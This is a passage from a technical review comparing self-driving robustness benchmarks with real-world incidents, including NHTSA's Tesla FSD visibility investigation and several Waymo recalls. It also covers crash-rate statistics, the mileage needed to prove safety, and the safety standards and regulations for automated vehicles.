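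*Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) tested a policy that drives from a live camera image. The policy was trained only in simulation, and the small vehicle it drove avoided obstacles in a laboratory corridor in every trial. The vehicle's path varied more from side to side than in simulation, and its top speed was 0.3 m/s, about a twentieth of the Passat's.

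These tests mainly check whether a policy can transfer to a vehicle, not how it handles damaged or hostile inputs. Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir attacked a policy trained with PPO on Duckietown, a platform for small self-driving robots, but only in its simulator, and left tests on the physical robot to future work. Their attacks during training made the agent drive in circles or the wrong way down the road. Pan and colleagues' printed patch, which misled a toy robot, is a rare physical attack on a policy of this kind.

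## Comparing test results with the record on public roads

In every test described so far, researchers began by choosing a disturbance. On public roads, investigators start with something a car did wrong and have to find the cause. The table compares five such cases, all from the USA, with the most similar test from earlier sections. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a human driver must supervise at all times, while Waymo's robotaxis have no driver.

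| Case | What the system perceived or decided | Nearest test | What that test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD: nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal | Did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or gave a warning only just before the crash | Fog and strong sunlight in Dong and colleagues' suite | Whether the system notices the problem and warns the driver in time |
| Waymo: flooded road, April 2026 | Detected the water, slowed down and drove on | Wet ground in Robo3D | Water too deep to drive through |
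| Waymo: stopped school buses, from September 2025 | Slowed or stopped, decided that it was in the way, and set off again | Closed-loop routes in CARLA | A bus with its stop arm out |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes, from April 2026 | Did not recognise the closure, or put avoiding other hazards first | Motorway work zones in *WorkIng* | A rolling police roadblock |
| Waymo: officer directing traffic, May 2026 | Stopped as told, lost sight of the officer and drove on | Runs of missed frames | An order that still applies when the officer is hidden |

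None of the published accounts lists reinforcement learning as a cause. Only the Tesla case mainly involves impaired sensors. In three of the four Waymo cases, the car had detected the water, the bus or the officer before it responded wrongly.

### Glare, fog and a late warning

Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Separate software is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. In March 2026 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, upgraded its investigation of that software to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software missed common conditions such as glare or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further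 crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

On Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C, a corrupted version of KITTI, the camera-only detector ImVoxelNet lost most of its AP in fog but very little in strong sunlight. These results would have warned a tester about fog, but the tester could easily have given glare low priority. The drives on the Volkswagen Passat were a better guide to the risk from glare, because the original steering network failed all three of its drives in real glare. Neither system resembles Tesla's closely enough to predict how FSD would behave.

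AP also can't measure the alleged defect. A driver can take over when a camera fails, but only after noticing the failure. The closest measure in the corruption suites is DRIVE-C's "sensor health" value, which a network estimated poorly from video.

A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 7.6 m/s² needs 51 metres to stop, but visibility in MultiCorrupt's thickest fog is 50 metres. At this speed, even a car that detects every obstacle the moment it comes into view would hit a stationary one, so it has to recognise the fog and slow down before an obstacle appears.

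In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for measurements similar to those in a corruption benchmark. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the fog density or visibility range if Tesla knows it. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and how long it then takes to alert the driver. An engineer could compare these figures directly with a stopping distance.

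Another question concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. This could delay a driver's reaction without affecting what the system detects. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and the investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

### Cars that detected the hazard and drove on

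On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be impassable and continued at reduced speed. Continuing was the mistake, and Robo3D's wet-ground test, which hardly affected any detector, would not have predicted it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and restricted where and when they could drive, but was still working on a permanent fix in May.

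The school-bus failure came from a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users intend to do, as Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing. In the event that prompted NHTSA's investigation, a Waymo drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off. Waymo knew of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

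Failures this rare seldom show up in ordinary test drives. NHTSA put Waymo's mileage at about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, so the 12 citations came from roughly 15 million miles, or one every 1.2 million. A tester who drove 10,000 miles on ordinary routes would have had about a 1% chance of getting a citation, although there were probably more violations than citations. A simulated bus with its stop arm out might have exposed the fault in a few runs, if someone had rerun the scenario after every software change.

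Waymo installed a fix by 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

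A similar thing happened with closed freeway lanes. In April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven entered closed lanes near San Francisco by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that in the second group the software may have prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. Waymo updated its cars in June and returned to the freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded 11 more incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. At the end of November it still had no permanent remedy.

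An existing benchmark comes closer to covering this failure than any of Waymo's others, because *WorkIng* consists of motorway work zones. Nobody has published Waymo's results on it, so it is unclear whether testing on it would have revealed the fault. The new incidents after the June update also suggest that passing known cases is weak evidence that a system will handle new ones.

*Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car-news site AutoSpies, reports that in the crash involving the police officer, the car stopped when the officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. The car had to remember the order to stop, so a tracker that remembered only where the officer was standing would not have been enough. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November.

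Existing tests are better suited to detecting some failures. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, including running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. CARLA's driving score already penalises running a red light, so a long enough closed-loop test could reveal a tendency to do so, whatever the cause.

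Other hazards fall outside KITTI's detection score altogether. In 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after minor crashes with obstacles such as gates and chains.

It can also be unclear whether the driving system failed at all. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA records minor injuries. In the closest test, Mei and colleagues checked whether an expert driver could have avoided a simulated crash. But the main question in Santa Monica is probably whether the car should already have been driving more slowly near a school, with children about and parked vehicles blocking the view.

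### Counting crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. Seven of the nine crashes in the Tesla visibility investigation came from these reports or from the media. For that investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before it, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about 420 metres. This rule includes crashes in which the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment, but a counted crash was not necessarily caused by FSD.

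The reports may be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes that some could have gone unreported as a result. NHTSA also opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla said the delays were caused by a fault in its data collection, which it had since fixed. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe the three crashes using federal records and question how much the public can learn from these records, because parts are redacted.

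Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars could reflect a high or low crash rate, depending on how far the cars drove with FSD on in fog and glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but the request doesn't cover mileage by weather.

Rivers notes that in September 2026 Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes an earlier claim, based on 170 million miles, that Waymo's cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

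In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports to NHTSA. For human drivers, they used police crash records and mileage estimates from the same areas, limited to similar roads. They also corrected for crashes that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which has to report even minor contact.

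One objection is that the company carried out the comparison itself. Another is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it is easier than beating a sober driver in a new car. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of the industry's safety claims, also argues that robotaxis have not driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths. The true reduction in serious crashes could be smaller than 95%, but these objections don't make it likely that there was no reduction.

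Crash rates also leave out violations that don't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from either the school-bus fault or driving in closed freeway lanes, so neither affected its crash rate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". The low crash rate is compatible with the recalls, since a recall can address dangerous driving that hasn't caused a crash.

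### How many miles would prove it?

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to produce useful figures. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published the standard calculation in 2016, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same rate r as human drivers, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about

e^(−r · n)

Setting this to 5% gives the distance needed for 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe:

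n = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

The same reasoning gave the limits for test episodes without a collision. At two million miles a week, the fleet would need more than two and a half years to drive the required distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. In 170 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 16% chance of causing no deaths.

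The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, but companies keep changing their software. A version that runs for 12 weeks at two million miles a week covers 24 million miles, less than a tenth of the distance required. The August 2025 update introduced the school-bus fault into a fleet that had already driven 100 million miles, so the safety record of earlier versions could not rule it out. Simulated tests help because a company can repeat them on every version before release.

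### Keeping cars out of trouble

Operators can also prevent a failure by not driving where it might happen. Waymo first responded to the flood by adding weather restrictions and changing its maps, and it responded to the closed lanes by leaving the freeways. The industry calls the permitted roads, speeds and weather the operational design domain. For a robotaxi company, restricting this domain can be faster and more reliable than retraining a network, because the company owns the cars and decides where they go.

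These limits make the road record harder to compare with a corruption benchmark. If a fleet stays parked in thick fog, its crash rate doesn't show how well it drives in fog. The limits can also make a fleet look safer than it is compared with human drivers. Suppose human drivers have two serious crashes per million miles in good weather and six in storms, and do a tenth of their driving in storms. Their average is 2.4. A robotaxi with a rate of two that never goes out in a storm would appear 17% safer, although humans do just as well in good weather. This effect is far too small to explain a 95% reduction.

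A limit works only if a person or the software detects that the car has reached it. Waymo can take cars off the road when the forecast is bad. When a Tesla owner drives into a dust cloud, either the car's software or the driver has to recognise it.

### What standards and regulators require

ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. Developers have to identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the system in them, search for conditions they haven't thought of, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Results from a corruption suite could be part of the evidence, but the standard doesn't specify a suite or a minimum score.

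UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. It too sets no pass mark for perception or driving. Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator or contract makes them binding.

UN Regulation 157 is binding in countries that apply it and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision. Its tests include a blocked lane and another vehicle cutting in. It also requires manufacturers to have a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver. This requirement directly addresses the problem in the Tesla investigation, but the authorities assess the manufacturer's strategy rather than testing the car on a fixed set of corruptions. The UN's broader regulation for automated driving systems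 relies on a safety case, audits, track and road tests, and monitoring after approval.

The European Union approves fully automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426, which combines an audit of the manufacturer with tests in traffic scenarios. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so it is going through a separate process. The Dutch authority gave it provisional approval in April 2026, and Digital Trends expected an EU-wide vote in December at the earliest.

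In the USA, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and none tests whether driving software can recognise a pedestrian in fog. Tesla itself certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, before putting it into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day to examine how Tesla had certified the car. The agency can investigate and seek a recall once a defect appears, and states such as California can restrict driverless operation.

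None of these standards and rules requires a particular corruption benchmark or a test against adversarial perturbations with a stated ε. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage the risk of cyberattacks, but it doesn't prescribe such a test either. China's first mandatory standard for automated driving, which takes effect in July 2027, sets performance requirements for responding to hazards and calls for tests by outside organisations.

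If a public suite such as KITTI-C were compulsory, manufacturers could train on its simulated fog, just as RoboDistill was trained on the rain used in its test, and pass without their cars becoming much better in real weather. An authority could avoid this by keeping its test scenes private, as KITTI does with its test labels, and changing them regularly. It would also need to test the whole car, because the Waymo that detected the flood and kept driving would have passed a test of perception alone.
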